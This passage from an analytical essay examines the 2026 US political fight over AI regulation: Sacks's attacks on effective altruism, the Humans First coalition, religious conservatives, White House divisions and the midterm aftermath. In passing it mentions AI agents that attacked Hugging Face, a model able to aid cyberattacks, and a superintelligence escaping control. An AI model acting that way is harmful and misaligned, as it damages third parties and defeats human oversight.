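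Money best explains who opposed Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded regulator in the summer of 2026. Many executives supported the plan, but Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk each told Trump that they worried about who would run the regulator and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zuckerberg and Musk compete with those companies, and Huang, who sells chips to nearly everyone, gains from having many customers. Trump dropped the plan. The three men may have been right about where the power would go, and the plan's supporters had commercial interests too.

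### Anger at the Biden years

On 18 September, in *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (2026), Sacks compared AI evaluators with the "trust and safety" teams that social media companies set up to moderate posts. He wrote that those teams had censored conservatives during the Covid pandemic, and that the new plan was to place "unfireable EA minders" inside every AI company. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) made a similar case three days later. It pointed to an AI safety researcher who had come from the "counter-disinformation" field and had once called for special measures against Trump's posts.

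Anger at the Biden years explains the comparison with Covid better than any of the other motives does. The evaluators Amodei proposed would look for dangerous abilities and rogue behaviour rather than political opinions, and an investor who only wanted lighter rules could have said that testing is slow and expensive.

The underlying worry is reasonable, because an agency that can withhold approval can demand other things in return. Governments do try to shape what models say. In July 2025, Trump himself told federal agencies to buy only AI models free of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity policies. A law could address this worry by listing the dangers that justify blocking a model and excluding speech from them.

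Amy Kremer, a conservative activist who wants strict AI rules, draws the opposite conclusion from the same grievance. She says the "same Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" now want unchecked power to develop AI.

### A convenient opponent, and a rival

Effective altruism is a good target for politicians because it is small, mostly left-leaning and unknown to most voters, so attacking it loses them few votes. The September campaign and the White House memo both came shortly before the midterms, which fits an electoral motive. But that motive doesn't explain Andreessen's attacks in 2023, when no election was near.

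Hegseth and Michael attack effective altruism but worry about AI themselves. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*, relaying a *Politico* report from May 2026, describes three camps in the administration. Sacks wanted the least regulation. Hegseth and Michael were more cautious, and one official called them "AI hawks who are afraid of it". Another official said that Hegseth thought a planned order on AI testing didn't go far enough. Their quarrel with Anthropic over military use therefore explains their hostility better than a desire to prevent oversight does.

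Rivalry with Anthropic can't explain how the hostility began, since the company was still small in 2023, but it could help explain why Anthropic has been the main target since October 2025. Altman also called for a slowdown, and Hassabis proposed the regulator, but neither has drawn as much anger as Amodei. But Anthropic had given the administration other reasons for anger by opposing its ban on state laws and refusing the Pentagon's terms. Sacks was a Trump adviser whose firm had invested in one of Anthropic's competitors, so his political and commercial motives are hard to separate.

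### Three weak arguments

Many of the attacks rely on arguments that are weaker than they seem. One treats a loose network as a single actor. Sacks said on his 13 November podcast that "all the safetyist groups, the EAs, are deeply aligned with Anthropic", and that the company had funded all of them for years (Freedom Bunker's *Was Jensen Taken Out Over Open Source?* (2026)). He was explaining why such groups might be celebrating after Huang lost his job at Nvidia.

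Most of the money came from sources other than Anthropic, chiefly Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's fund. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are an exception, but they began only in February 2026. The groups also disagree with one another. MIRI's treaty would stop Anthropic's most important work, and Encode AI's Nathan Calvin was furious about the company's draft bill. Critics who treat all these groups as one actor see any agreement among them as a plot and hold each responsible for what the others say.

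A second weak argument is that people's funding explains their beliefs. The Dossier says that the staff of Humans First, the group Kremer chairs, are in effect paid to deliver "a message drafted by those leftist donors". It shows that the group's founders worked for an organisation with money from Coefficient Giving, but not that any donor drafted anything. Joe Allen, a senior fellow at the group, published a book attacking transhumanism in 2023, well before Humans First existed.

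The same newsletter, The Dossier, provides a good counterexample to the idea that funding decides what people say. In a later article, it complains that an institution close to effective altruism pays the salary of the NBC reporter who covered the story. But it also boasts that his report confirmed the newsletter's main findings, which he would have suppressed if his funding decided what he said.

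The third argument uses people's strange beliefs to discredit an unrelated claim. Dossier cites a 2015 article in which MacAskill and Askell argued that killing predators such as lions could reduce animal suffering. It adds that this would save farm animals like chickens, but lions mostly eat wild animals. The Foundation for Freedom Online similarly objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders. Neither opinion affects whether METR correctly counted the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and other investigators can check that count. A person's politics matter more when the job requires judgement, such as deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The foundation would have a fair point if it asked for evaluators with a wider range of views.

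AI safety advocates use some of the same arguments. In an op-ed for *The Washington Times*, Kremer (2026) warned of "an avalanche of globalist money" and "Big AI billionaires", though her own group started with help from an organisation funded by a Facebook co-founder's foundation. In a Future of Life Institute statement (Hardin, 2026), Anthony Aguirre called the campaign for human control of AI "an immune response to Silicon Valley's reckless race-to-replace humans". He treats Silicon Valley as a single actor, though many people trying to slow AI down live and work there. Even Mowshowitz, who usually answers opponents point by point, sometimes dismisses them as "the usual suspects" with "the usual tactics".

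### Bannon, Kremer and Humans First

Sacks speaks for only part of the right. The Institute for Family Studies' *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* (2025) described a revolt against him in December 2025, after Congress declined to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill. Trump signed an executive order against such laws later that month anyway, which gave right-wing populists another reason to resent Sacks.

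In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies asked the president to have the government test and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Mills reported that the signers included Steve Bannon, Kremer and the Republican consultant Brendan Steinhauser. They wrote that America didn't become great "by allowing unelected elites to experiment on the public", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. Sankar makes much the same complaint about effective altruists, while the populists apply it to the companies building AI.

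Humans First organised the letter. Kremer, who helped found the Tea Party movement and organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, gives the group a conservative reputation that effective altruists lack. But two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in January 2026, and the center gave it a start-up loan, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. At first Humans First had a right wing under Kremer and a left wing under Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser.

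In March the group met at a church in New York. According to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, the audience included engineers worried about creativity and neighbours worried about electricity prices. Half an hour into the meeting, Sacks wrote on X that the group was "a censorship power play". Musk shared the accusations and called them "troubling".

Sacks had good reason to question the group's origins, but the letter it later organised called for tests of powerful models and contained no plan to censor anyone. Other conservative outlets sided with him. The Daily Wire pointed out that one prominent organiser had worked on climate campaigns for the left-wing Sunrise Movement. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting" face of a movement that effective altruists had launched.

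In April Kremer became chair, and the group said it would focus on conservatives while its progressive staff formed a separate organisation. The Dossier took this as an admission that the original coalition was fake. It could also mean that the conservatives had taken over. Local Republicans have joined. The group's Florida director is vice chair of the party in Sarasota County, and she and Kremer campaigned there for Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill with help from Bannon's show, as Spitfire News reported.

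### Religious conservatives

Many religious conservatives fear that AI will replace people in work, friendship and family life, so they can support safety rules without sharing Yudkowsky's forecasts. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders who had supported Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, told him in an open letter that they favoured AI tools that cure disease but opposed smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. Faith groups and conservative broadcasters also backed the Future of Life Institute's March 2026 declaration, alongside unions and progressive organisations. Geoffrey Miller, a conservative effective altruist, made a similar argument at the National Conservatism Conference.

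These allies want some things that effective altruists don't. A law written mainly to protect children and jobs might do little to prevent a superintelligence from escaping control. But the allies' involvement makes it hard to say that fear of AI belongs to one secular, left-wing movement.

### The split in the White House

Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, have often disagreed with Sacks. In spring 2026 their colleagues spent months preparing an executive order under which companies would let the government review new models before release. Anthropic's Mythos model had frightened officials because it could help people carry out cyberattacks, and Bessent worried about the banks. In May Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap the order in a last-minute call, which surprised and annoyed Wiles and Bessent. They later got Trump to sign a slimmer version.

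The *Journal* reports that from then on, Wiles, Bessent and other officials met almost daily to discuss safeguards. Their private concern is hard to reconcile with the president's public claim that the danger was a hoax.

The writer Robert Wright said on a podcast with Shapira that Sacks was "pushed out" as czar in March, partly because Wiles disliked his interference in policy. His only source was a person he didn't name. The 130-day legal limit would also explain the departure, and the call in May shows that Sacks kept his access to Trump.

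Musk's position is the hardest to classify. He has warned about AI for more than a decade, and in September he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. In the same year he promoted the attack on Humans First, helped to stall the industry-funded regulator and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Republican candidates. He could consistently believe both that AI is dangerous and that his competitors shouldn't control the body that oversees it. But his own AI company also benefits if no such body exists.

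### After the elections

The Democrats' victory in November gave conservative critics of the tech right a practical argument against it. According to Joe Miller and Stephen Morris in *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون* ("The United States turns on the barons of Silicon Valley"), Steinhauser said the Republican Party should send the tech people back to Silicon Valley and distance itself from Musk, Huang and Sacks. Kremer said Republicans had gambled on AI money and ignored their voters. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, predicted that the technology companies would now return to the left.

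Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, drew a milder lesson in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026), urging the party to turn Trump's voluntary accord with the AI companies into law before 2028.

The result was a defeat for the tech right's alliance with the Republicans, but it doesn't show that voters sided with effective altruists. Democratic candidates mostly campaigned against data centres and billionaires. Incoming governors in several states, including Ohio, Georgia and Michigan, support some form of moratorium on new data centres. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia did warn of human extinction in his victory speech. They also quote Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, who thought the Iran war and its effects at home mattered more to voters than AI.

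Some of the companies adapted quickly. Palantir and Meta hired lobbyists with closer ties to Democrats when they expected a Democratic win, and OpenAI hired a daughter of Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate. We would expect businesses to protect their interests this way whatever their executives believe. Sacks didn't soften his position, and said it was "100%" certain that Democrats would make a major push for AI legislation.

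Trump hasn't abandoned his technology allies either. Huang got his job at Nvidia back within weeks, largely because Trump intervened (Singal, in *Contempt For America Underpins Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement As Nvidia CEO*). Some former Trump staffers turned on one another over the defeat, and there were calls for Wiles to lose her job (Esposito (2026), in *MAGA Civil War Heats Up With Susie Wiles Demand*). If she left, Sacks would have one fewer opponent in the White House.

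Some Democrats want to restrict AI much more than the administration does. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants to halt advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, campaigned for a cabinet-level agency that could block models and order a shutdown.

Some Republicans had moved towards regulation before the vote. John Thune, the party's Senate leader, and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would let the government block models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. In the House, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, co-sponsored a bill that would let the homeland security secretary shut down AI products.

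These Republicans will matter in the new Congress because Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to pass most bills and about a dozen to override a Trump veto.
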